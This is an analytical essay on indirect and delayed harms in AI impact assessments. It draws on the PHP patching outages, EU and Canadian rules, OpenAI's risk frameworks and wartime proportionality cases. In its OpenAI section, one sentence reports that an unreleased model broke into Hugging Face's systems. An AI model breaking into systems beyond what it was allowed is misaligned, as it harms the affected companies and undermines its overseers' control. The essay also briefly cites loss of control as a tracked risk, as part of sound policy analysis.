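# Second-order and delayed harms in AI impact assessments

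## What second-order and delayed harms are

An AI impact assessment is a structured review of an AI system's likely effects on people, made to inform a decision about the system, usually whether to deploy it and on what conditions. The system's own output is the easiest thing to assess, because an assessor can run the system and count the errors. Second-order (or indirect) harms occur only because users, firms or institutions respond to the system in a certain way. Delayed harms stay invisible for months or years. An assessor can easily leave out both.

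In a recent example, organisations rushed to repair software security flaws that AI tools had found, and some of the repairs knocked systems offline. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. AI had helped to find those flaws. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month, and the administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked to one another or that attackers had caused them.

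### From a flaw in PHP to an outage at the NSA

A causal pathway is the chain of steps that links an act to a harm, written out so that a reader can check each step. The pathway for the NSA outage is roughly as follows.

1. Auditors show that a flaw is dangerous. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody then had a working attack. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on other people's servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.
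2. The PHP project releases a repair on 21 October, the day after identifiers for the flaws began to circulate online and upset the planned disclosure.
3. Organisations that run PHP install the repair.
4. Some of their systems fail to restart. Clayton said in a television interview that patching had caused systems "to not come back up" as expected.
5. The NSA has three days of disruption on its network, as Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported, and some of its facilities open late.

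The evidence is better for the fourth step than for the first. Clayton's statement supports the fourth, and *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Clayton was right. The NSA said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with patching but does not confirm it. As for the first step, Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability. If it was one of the October pair, as Clayton's reference to the previous month's PHP alert suggests, the answer is mixed because, according to the PHP Foundation's history, a person noticed the problem and the reports of 2026 showed how bad it was.

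Direct harm is harm that a system's own output or decision causes, with no further actor or event in between. If an auditing tool had crashed the server it was testing, that would be direct harm. Indirect harm passes through at least one further step. Here, the PHP project wrote the repair after the auditors' report, and the NSA's own technicians installed it before the network went dead. Delayed harm can be observed only well after the act that caused it, and here the gap was fourteen weeks.

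Whether a harm counts as direct depends on which act the assessor is looking at. The failed restart is close to a direct harm of the PHP repair, because the machine does not restart after technicians install it, but it is several steps removed from the AI tool that prompted the repair. An assessor therefore has to name the act before classifying the harms, and two assessors who name different acts will classify the same outage differently without either being wrong.

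Whether a harm is indirect and whether it is delayed are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. People often conflate the two because long causal chains tend to take time. The first three examples below are invented.

| | Visible at once | Visible well after the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | An automated insulin pump gives too large a dose, and the patient collapses within the hour. | A system that sets X-ray doses sets them slightly too high, and some patients develop cancer ten years later. |
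| **Indirect** | A navigation app sends thousands of drivers down one street, and the queue blocks an ambulance. | Auditors report a flaw in August, and an agency's network fails in November after technicians install the repair. |

The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm are detected in different ways. To anticipate the blocked ambulance, an assessor must think about how drivers will behave, but a week of observation would be enough to see it. To detect the harm in the X-ray case, someone must keep records for a decade and still be responsible for reviewing them at the end, but they don't need a theory of anyone's behaviour.

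Cumulative harm is harm from many acts or systems together, each of which may look minor alone. Senator Mark Warner described the November outages in these terms, saying that AI puts pressure on organisations to repair flaws "often all at once", on systems not built for that pace (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). A single patch is routine, so an assessor who looked at one AI-discovered flaw at a time would find little to report. The PHP Foundation describes a less noticed case, in which AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports that reach PHP's small security team. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, each of which took a little time. Harm can also build up through a feedback loop, in which a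 system's decisions change the data or conditions on which its later decisions depend.

### What would have happened otherwise

To say that the AI audit harmed the NSA is to compare the actual world with one in which the audit never took place. That second world is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Perhaps the flaw would have gone unnoticed for years, and the NSA lost three days for no benefit so far. Perhaps criminals or a foreign service would have found it first, and the three lost days were a small harm by comparison. OpenAI relies on this possibility, and Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that the company says frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. Representative Jim Himes, whom Starks also quotes, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but still called it vital. A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that the PHP developers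 would have repaired the underlying problem without the audit. They had known of it since 2024 and had several candidate repairs. The NSA might then have had the same disruption in another year.

Depending on the choice, the audit did net harm, did net good or changed little except the date. The published evidence doesn't settle which. Net good seems the most plausible over a long enough period, given how many people now search for such flaws with AI, but that is a judgement about attackers' skill, not about the outage itself.

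Attribution is the related problem of deciding how much of an observed harm is due to a given act or actor. After the November outages, people quickly disagreed about it. Clayton told a House committee that the incidents were unrelated, and Representative James Walkinshaw replied at the same hearing that they were "not coincidences", because everyone was frantically patching. Both could be right, since two outages can share a background pressure without either causing the other. According to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, officials at the hearing pointed to emerging AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure and more frequent patching and upgrades, but did not say how much each contributed.

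According to the headline of Starks's article, there is a mounting consensus that patching AI-discovered flaws fuelled the outages. That is a reasonable conclusion for the NSA outage. The evidence for the others is weaker. It consists mainly of lawmakers' statements and press reports about private briefings in Congress, and the companies gave other explanations. Microsoft said that AI had no part in its outage and traced the trouble to a latent defect in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. An assessor who attributed the whole month's disruption to AI would be overcounting, probably by a lot.

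### How an impact assessment works

Most impact assessments, whatever their subject, follow roughly the same five steps. Suppose a company is assessing an AI tool that searches for software flaws.

- **Screening** settles whether the tool needs an assessment at all.
- **Scoping** fixes which effects, which people and what period the assessor will look at.
- **Appraisal** is the estimate itself: how likely each effect is, and how large, against the counterfactual.
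- **Mitigation** covers changes that would reduce the harm. After the November outages, for instance, the US homeland security secretary said the administration would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect.
- **Monitoring** means checking afterwards what actually happened.

Indirect harms are mostly lost at scoping. If the scope is "harm to the software under test", it excludes the NSA's network, however careful the appraisal is. Delayed harms can be included in the scope and still be missed, because monitoring stops too early or never starts. The usual timing of assessments makes this worse. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments in five fields (human rights, data protection, privacy, public finance and the environment) and found that most are done before the system is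 built, with a few done afterwards to investigate what went wrong. They also expect algorithms to be difficult to assess, because the harms are often spread thinly over many people and may come from several layers of systems that different organisations manage.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a measurable stand-in for harm, chosen by people, and is distinct from the harm itself. In an environmental assessment, the impact on a river is the difference between expected pollutant levels with and without the project. The harm is that people fall ill, lose a crop, or stop going to the river. Tracing the causal pathway from impact to harm takes a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn.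 An assessor who consults only the chemist has not yet measured any harm.

One of their AI examples is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The designers wanted to find children in danger, but the tool predicted whether the agency would receive another report about a child it had screened out, and whether a child it had screened in would go into foster care. Both outcomes are actions by agencies or neighbours rather than abuse itself, and a child whom nobody reports appears in neither figure. In a simpler example from Kozlowska (2021), *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a company may require that its face recognition model's accuracy differ by no more than 10% between demographic groups, and meet that target, without learning how repeated misrecognition affects a person.

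It matters, then, who picks the stand-in. Metcalf and colleagues say it emerges from negotiation between the organisation that runs the project and a "forum", a body that can judge the assessment and demand changes. A company that acts as its own forum may define impacts to suit itself. Even an honest assessor faces what they call the assessor's regress, in which the only way to find out whether an assessment has caught all the harms is to assess the harms again. They propose that regulators, technical experts and the people affected reach agreement in front of a forum with real power. That would make an assessment more legitimate, and probably more complete, but it would not reveal a harm that none of the participants had thought of. They mention once-permitted levels of lead exposure, which later research linked to cognitive and behavioural damage in children. Broader consultation might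 have helped, but researchers had to measure exposed children to show the damage.

Assessors still need stand-ins, because they need numbers to compare one design with another, and grief and humiliation have no units. But the gap between the number and the harm tends to widen with every step in the pathway. "Three days of disruption" is a valid impact, yet it is hard to say what harm it stands for at the NSA, where sources told Matishak that classified national security work continued unimpeded. The four-hour halt to US flights that same month looks much smaller when measured by duration, but it very likely hurt more people.

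### Three questions for any such harm

**Should this harm be counted?** The consequences of an act never end, so an assessor needs a rule for where to stop counting. A common rule is to count what was reasonably foreseeable, meaning what a competent person with the available information should have expected when deciding, though courts in different fields apply the test differently. The PHP case shows that this rule can cover harms quite far down a chain of consequences. PHP's security team had put off a repair partly because each option risked breaking compatibility, opening a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team could not have foreseen the NSA's involvement, but it knew that a repair might break things somewhere.

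It can be unclear who should count a second-order or delayed harm. The auditors knew about the flaw, the PHP project knew about the repair, and the NSA knew about its own network, but nobody saw the whole pathway. Laws on AI divide duties between the developers of a system and the organisations that deploy it, so neither may be responsible for a harm that arises between them.

Estimating the size of a harm requires knowing what would have happened without the act, which no one can observe. The best substitute is a comparison group of similar people or places that the act did not affect. For the outages, an assessor could compare agencies that installed the PHP repair in October with agencies that waited, if the agencies would release their records. Without such a comparison, an assessor can count the days of disruption but can only guess how many of them AI caused.

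## What current AI assessments ask about indirect harm

Nobody collects the records for such a comparison unless an assessment requires them, and assessment requirements vary widely depending on who wrote them. Five instruments give a fair picture of current practice: the EU AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, the same law's rules on systemic risk, a questionnaire for Canadian government departments, an international standard, and a framework that OpenAI wrote for itself. Some apply to the organisation that uses a system and others to the company that builds the underlying model. The organisation using a system can see the people affected but often knows little about the model, while the developer knows the model but often can't see the people it affects.

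### What the users of a system must ask

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do this before they first use most kinds of system that the Act classes as high-risk. The duty also applies to any firm that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI, although the Act classes that use as high-risk too. Systems that help to run roads, water and electricity are exempt, presumably because lawmakers saw infrastructure as a matter of safety rather than rights. This exemption is awkward for assessing indirect harm, because few failures have effects as widespread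 as those of a power cut.

The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the use is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. The deployer must also set out who will oversee the system and what steps the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses software to decide which payments to suspend while staff check a claim. A claimant whose money stops falls behind with the rent and loses the flat eight months later. An assessment under Article 27 could include this harm, because the claimant's children could count as a group that the use is likely to affect, and eviction is a specific risk of harm. But the article does not require the office to look past the suspended payment. The office must describe the period in which it will use the system, but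 not how long the effects will last. The article also does not mention cumulative harm, so if the tax office runs a similar check on the same families, each office can assess only its own system and find the effect tolerable.

Delayed harm is also hard to capture because the duty applies to the first use. Afterwards, the deployer updates the assessment if it "considers" that a required element has changed, and there is no fixed review date. The eviction therefore enters the assessment only if somebody at the office has noticed it, and the office has little reason to follow people whose claims it has closed. Much will depend on the questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must write for deployers. One question there about what happens to people a year later would probably do more to bring delayed harm into assessments than any reading of the article.

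In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus delayed the start of the part of the Act that includes Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the article covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication, with entry into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) picks out eight changes for companies to act on, none of which changes what the assessment must contain.

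According to Orrick, systems already on the EU market before the new date come under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool in mid-2027 and leaves it unchanged may never have to assess it under Article 27. This rule matters for slow harms because an assessor could observe delayed effects in tools that have been running for years.

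Canada's questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, is more direct about time. Federal departments have had to complete it since 2020 before they automate administrative decisions. One question covers how long the impacts of a decision will last, from brief to perpetual, and another covers whether the impacts can be reversed. Each question has four possible answers, worth one to four points.

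Suppose the benefits office were Canadian, and answered that some impacts may last for years and would be difficult to reverse. Each answer would score three points, for a total of six out of a possible eight. The tool adds these to the points from several dozen other questions, on subjects such as the project, the algorithm and the data, and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. If the total came to 55%, the system would be at Level III of four, where a person must make the final decision. But the office can also earn points for mitigation, such as consulting people, testing the data and offering an appeal. If it earns at least 80% of those points, 15% is deducted from its score, which would bring this system down to Level II, where the software may decide alone.

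The directive behind the questionnaire describes Level II decisions as ones whose impacts are likely to be reversible and short-term, but this office has said that its impacts are neither. The deduction has some basis, because a quick appeal would prevent some evictions, but some of the mitigation points reward procedures that do nothing to shorten a harm. Because the questionnaire adds everything into one total, unrelated answers can outweigh a lasting effect. The questions also concern the effects of one department's decisions, so, like Article 27, they miss the family that two departments are checking at once.

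ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a standard on AI impact assessment from the two main international standards bodies, has the widest scope. It covers effects on individuals, groups and whole societies, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and advises organisations to revisit the assessment during the system's life. An assessor who followed it in good faith would have good reason to record the eviction. However, the standard is guidance. It sets no threshold at which a harm must change a decision, and an organisation that records the suspended payment but not the eviction has broken no rule.

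### What the developers of a model must ask

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. The most capable of these models carry "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to their high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the firms between the model and the final user).

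This definition is broad enough to cover many indirect harms. Harm that spreads along a value chain is indirect almost by definition, "society as a whole" excludes little, and there is no time limit. However, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes harm that an ordinary model would cause equally if enough people used it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers may sign to show that they comply, narrows what they must assess. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer must also identify any other systemic risks its model poses. The Code suggests candidates, including concentration of power and harm to public mental health, the environment, economic security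 and democratic processes. It also lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Several of these features, such as effects that cascade or are hard to reverse, suit slow or indirect harms, but another is that the risk can materialise quickly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the Code and a Californian law on the most advanced models, covers only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI was also asked to find further systemic risks, but the summary includes none. The full version that regulators see may cover more.

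OpenAI treats even these four risks unevenly. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release catches influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable up to a point, because whether a campaign works depends on its audience. The document also gives an example of systemic risk, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". The definition is broader than this example, but its only numerical thresholds exclude deaths that occur one at a time in separate incidents.

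OpenAI's own rules predate these laws. The published version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, sets out which dangers the company tests for before it releases a model and what it does if a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds.

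A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. A hypothetical chatbot illustrates how they apply. It is slightly too reassuring about medical symptoms, so some users put off seeing a doctor. If it has 500 million users and raises their yearly risk of death by an average of ten in a million, it causes 5,000 additional deaths a year.

| Criterion | What it requires | The reassuring chatbot |
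|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway to severe harm | Meets it: reassurance, delay, late diagnosis, death |
| Measurable | Tests of the model's capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Probably fails: a test can grade the advice, but the deaths depend on who would otherwise have gone to a doctor |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Meets it |
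| Net new | An outcome that was not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Doubtful: search engines also misled patients |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt immediately, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Fails: the deaths are spread out, and the company could correct the chatbot |

The criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly and that somebody could in principle put right, but they do not exclude harm just because it is indirect. The harm at the top of OpenAI's list, from a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen, is indirect because it depends on a further actor. The third tracked category, after weapons and cyberattacks, is AI that speeds up AI research. That pathway is very indirect, since the concern is that new dangers could appear faster than the company's oversight can cope with.

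The last criterion is sensible in that a company can respond to a gradual, correctable harm once it appears, whereas it would get no second attempt with a pandemic. But this only works if someone is looking for the harm. Among 500 million people, several million die every year, so an extra 5,000 deaths would raise the total by little more than 0.1%. No one would notice the increase without a study designed to find it, with a comparison group, so the harm could continue for a very long time even if it would be easy to remedy once known.

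The clearest omission is persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the first version of the Framework and removed in the 2025 version. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed instead to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of misuse and its support for laws on labelling AI content. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version as a whole, though some praised its clearer categories. A year later, the EU Code had put manipulation back on OpenAI's list through the other framework, but without a threshold.

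The NSA outage is missing for a different reason. Cybersecurity is a tracked category and meets all five criteria, but the harms OpenAI lists under it are all attacks, whereas the outage followed from a repair. For very capable models, the Framework prescribes contributing to better cyberdefence tools, among other measures. That is probably right on balance, but OpenAI could follow its own rules perfectly and never consider what happens when thousands of organisations have to patch at once.

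### Why the lists are narrow

The best reason to keep such rules short is that a duty has to be testable. If a law requires a developer to prevent damage to society, neither the developer nor a regulator can tell when the developer has complied. The Omnibus's postponement of the high-risk duties gives some support to this argument. Future of Privacy Forum attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards for meeting those duties, which are far more concrete than "consider effects on democracy".

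A measurable threshold can also halt development. OpenAI's Framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, development stops until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, postponed its largest planned run of that kind, and delayed many research projects until stricter security was in place. The threshold was not the only pressure on OpenAI. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening. Still, it is hard to think of a case in which a general duty to consider social effects has delayed a model.

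OpenAI's other stated reason for setting a high bar is to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. Someone who sees a serious chance of an engineered pandemic would not want the small team testing for it to spend weeks on harms such as rent arrears. The company adds that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

The blogger thezvi's fundamental objection to the approach, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is that it applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. This is a problem for catastrophes as well as slow harms, because the first instance of a new kind of disaster has no name and no test. It is worse for slow harms because people notice a missed catastrophe when it happens and then add it to the list, while a slow harm that no assessor looks for produces no event that would prompt anyone to add it.

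Gaps in one document would matter little if another covered them, but nobody designed these instruments to fit together. OpenAI can fairly say that governments, not the company itself, should judge its effect on democracy. Other instruments do cover some of the remaining risks. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes very large online platforms assess their own systemic risks. But the reassuring chatbot's harm is too slow for the Preparedness Framework, its maker has no obligations under Article 27 because it is not a public body, and the Code of Practice lets the developer decide whether this sort of harm to public health is a risk worth listing.

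The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts indirect harms in a separate category. It distinguishes risks from malicious use, risks from malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread deployment of AI across society. The AI Act's "systemic risk" is a different concept that would include a single terrorist attack, which the Report classifies as malicious use. The Report's chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy.

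The separate category makes sense because cumulative harm may involve neither a malicious user nor a faulty system. For example, a hundred firms might each use a sound product for a lawful purpose and together change how people find work. The harm depends on how many people adopt AI and what they stop doing as a result, which a developer can't measure by testing a model before release. It can't be attributed to one developer either, since customers who left would mostly go to a competitor. The Report can therefore cover aspects of cumulative harm that none of the five instruments can, but it is written to inform governments, and no decision about any particular system depends on it.

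### What developers publish

Companies could publish far more than they are required to. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether they do. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

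Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 meant a vague statement that the developer checks for the problem, 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The gap is real, but the way the outside studies were selected favors them. Reuel and colleagues searched for work on each of the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper about bias in language models is unlikely to score 0 for bias, while a developer's release report gets a 0 for every subject it leaves out. The developers' score is more informative, and it is low even without the comparison. The scores measure only whether a report gives details, so a detailed description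 of a poor test would get full marks.

Only 8% of developers' reports (15 of 186) said anything about the labour of labellers and moderators, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation doesn't apply to carbon emissions, a cumulative and delayed harm that can be measured, at least by the company that pays for the electricity. Yet developers report less about environmental costs than they used to. The average score for this category was 2.25 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 among those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure rests on only four models, so the exact size of the drop means little, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline when they compared successive releases by the same companies.

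This is a problem for the argument from testability, because developers who left out slow harms only because nobody could measure them would still include the measurable ones. The team interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that build models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The sample is small, and few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America, but their accounts fit the figures better than the idea that companies lost the ability to measure their energy use.

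Outside researchers can make up for part of this. They can test a public model for bias without anyone's permission, and they do it in more detail than the developers. But they can't assess harms that depend on internal company information, such as how much electricity a training run used or what a moderator earned, unless the developer discloses it.

A developer can at least partly assess all seven subjects without knowing what people will use the model for. The taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues adopted also has a level for effects on people and society, such as lost trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. They left it out of their study because those effects depend on how organisations deploy a model, which its developer often doesn't know. Deployers do know, but in the EU, Article 27 will not oblige any of them until December 2027 to write down what harm they expect.

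## Attacks on power and water systems in the law of war

Military commanders had a duty to consider the harm they expect long before AI impact assessments existed. The duty comes from Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and most lawyers think it also binds states that never joined. Like an AI assessor, a commander has to decide in advance how far down a causal pathway to look. Lawyers have debated that question in detail, and two air campaigns over Iraq provide evidence of what a commander can miss.

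### What a commander has to weigh

The proportionality rule applies when an attack on a legitimate military target may also harm civilians. The commander must compare the deaths, injuries and property damage that the attack may be expected to cause among civilians with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage, the attack is illegal. A power station that supplies both an army base and a hospital can be a legitimate target, but the commander must include the hospital's loss of power in the comparison. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, and several of the legal writers cited in Robinson and Nohle's *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017) settle for a test of reasonableness.

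The word "expected" means that an attack is judged by what the commander could have expected beforehand, not by what happened afterwards. A strike that kills hundreds of civilians may be lawful if nobody could reasonably have predicted their deaths. A strike may also be unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody.

The commander's own beliefs don't settle the matter, because ignorance would then be a defence. *The Hawija airstrike* (Kanetake, 2022) explains that a study group of the International Law Association concluded in 2017 that commanders must take into account all indirect harm that "a reasonably well informed person" could reasonably foresee. A US Army handbook that Robinson and Nohle cite turns this into two questions, which are whether the commander gathered a reasonable amount of information and then acted reasonably on it.

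Only death, injury and damage to objects count as incidental harm in a proportionality assessment. In April 1999 a NATO missile hit the state broadcaster's building in Belgrade, killed sixteen people and interrupted broadcasts for some hours. The deaths count, but Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025) that the lost broadcasts do not, because losing information is neither an injury nor damage to an object. The same reasoning excludes lost wages, missed schooling and displacement. *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments* (Gillard, 2018) suggests that a commander could partly account for displacement by giving more weight to an inhabited house than to a deserted one, because its residents will have to flee.

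Reverberating effects are civilian harm that follows from the damage an attack does, such as disease after water supplies fail. According to Kolb, lawyers for many years applied the rule only to harm around the point of impact, and moved away from that reading fairly recently. Gillard's examples include both delayed harm, such as an injury from a bomblet that explodes months after the attack, and indirect harm, such as waterborne disease after a power cut stops water purification.

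### Iraq's electricity in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition attacked Iraq's electricity system and cut the country's generating capacity to 15% of its pre-war level. Water pumps, purification plants and sewage works depended on that electricity, and Iraq could no longer treat or dispose of its raw sewage. Hospitals lost capacity when they were likely to need more of it. They also could not refrigerate enough vaccines. This harm was probably the slowest to appear, because a child who misses a vaccination may not catch the disease until years later.

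Kolb puts the resulting civilian deaths at about 70,000, citing Robinson and Nohle. Estimating how many civilians would have died if Iraq had kept its electricity is especially hard here because UN sanctions had restricted the country's trade since August 1990, bombs had hit much besides power stations, and the government put down two uprisings in March 1991.

A researcher could compare death rates before and after the war, but the difference would include deaths from all these causes. Counting only deaths from waterborne disease comes closer to the effect of the power cuts, but it misses people who died at home without a diagnosis and includes deaths from disease that sanctions helped spread. Either method requires the researcher to judge how many deaths to attribute to the loss of electricity, so the figure is safer to read as "tens of thousands" than as an exact count.

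Kolb thinks the attackers may not have been able to foresee these deaths, because military planners then knew too little about long-term effects. This is only partly convincing. Any engineer in 1990 knew that an electric pump stops when the power fails, so each step was foreseeable on its own. But planners could plausibly have lacked evidence of how the steps combine across a country, how long repairs take and how many people fall ill in the meantime.

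By October 1991, within months of the attacks, an international study team had surveyed Iraq's electrical facilities as part of a health and welfare assessment. When a US-led coalition attacked Iraq again in 2003, it targeted power distribution with carbon-fibre bombs, which disable equipment temporarily instead of destroying it. In Kolb's view, the effects of the 1991 attacks are now common military knowledge, so a commander who planned the same campaign today could not plead ignorance.

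### The strike on Hawija in 2015

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a compound where the armed group ISIS made car bombs in Hawija, a city in northern Iraq. The planners had calculated that no civilians would die. The Intercept (2022) reports that the only civilian structure they expected to affect was a shed. But the bombs set off a large store of explosives, and the second explosion wrecked the surrounding district. A US military summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), counts 136 destroyed buildings and 127 severely damaged ones. The harm from this explosion was indirect, because it depended on what ISIS had stored in the compound, but it was immediate.

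At least 70 civilians died, according to a Dutch commission of inquiry, and at least 85 according to the peace organisation PAX. PAX's figure comes from survivors who were still in Hawija in 2021, and Kanetake notes that it probably leaves out unidentified people who had fled there from other towns.

The slower effects came through the city's services and economy. PAX and its partners interviewed 119 people directly affected by the strike, along with local officials and others, and Kanetake summarises their findings. The explosion damaged the electricity supply, which also stopped the water supply and farm irrigation. Workshops closed, food and medicine prices rose, and more families sent their children to work. The explosion also damaged the general hospital, and staff fled, so some of the injured died for lack of treatment. One man who lost seven relatives thought that two or three of them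 would have lived if the city had had proper medical supplies. These effects also made one another worse, since a family that had lost its main earner could not pay for treatment, and untreated injuries reduced its income further. The mayor later said that under 40% of buildings were standing again, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes.

The proportionality rule counts only some of these harms, including the deaths of patients for lack of treatment but not children leaving school. It is also hard to tell how much of the harm the strike caused, because many doctors had already fled and electricity was already short under ISIS. The city's weakness made the strike's effects worse, but the planners could have known about that weakness, and it was a reason to expect more harm from any given amount of damage.

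### What the planners could have known

After the strike, the US military's chief of targets wrote that "Secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy." The officer was probably right that the size of the explosion could not be estimated accurately, but the rule does not require a commander to predict the exact size of a harm. The military's method for estimating damage allowed for some secondary effects, such as plumes of chemical or radiological material. The planners described the target as a bomb factory and weapons cache, yet this prompted no concern about harm beyond the shed.

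The main conclusion of the Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), was that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. The commission's addendum (2026) restates this conclusion, which partly supports the chief of targets. But the commission also concluded that US and Dutch forces should have known that people lived in the industrial zone as well as working there. Iraqi cities are laid out that way, and public information from the International Organization for Migration showed that displaced people had come to Hawija. One businessman told the commission that he had let refugees use one of his premises in the area.

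According to the US Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA agreed with the choice of target but "noted the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighborhood". So although the planners had little chance of foreseeing this particular blast, they had a good chance of foreseeing that an error would do serious harm. The commission found that the responsible US commander knowingly took a risk because he gave great weight to the deaths that the car bombs could cause.

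The Dutch had less information. A Dutch officer at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar could veto any Dutch strike, but had no intelligence officer or lawyer there to help and could not see the CIA's comment. Before an earlier strike, in October 2014, a Dutch soldier in Qatar said he had to trust the American damage calculations because he could not inspect them. Even so, Airwars reports that the officer with the veto knew before the Hawija strike that the risk to civilians could exceed the estimate.

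Better information might not have changed the decision. Jumaa Inad, Iraq's defence minister when the commission met him, said he would have approved the strike even if he had foreseen the outcome, because the target was too important. Judging whether a harm is excessive is a separate step from foreseeing it, and better forecasting improves only the foreseeing.

### How far the duty reaches

Robinson and Nohle argue that commanders must count reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects. Part of their argument, as Kanetake summarises it, is that the treaty uses "concrete and direct" to describe only the military advantage, although the drafters could have applied the same words to civilian harm.

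Robinson and Nohle also rely on what states say and do. Under the British military manual, a commander who attacks a fuel depot must consider whether burning fuel could flow into a residential area. Switzerland and Norway have said that commanders must allow for the harm that unexploded munitions cause later.

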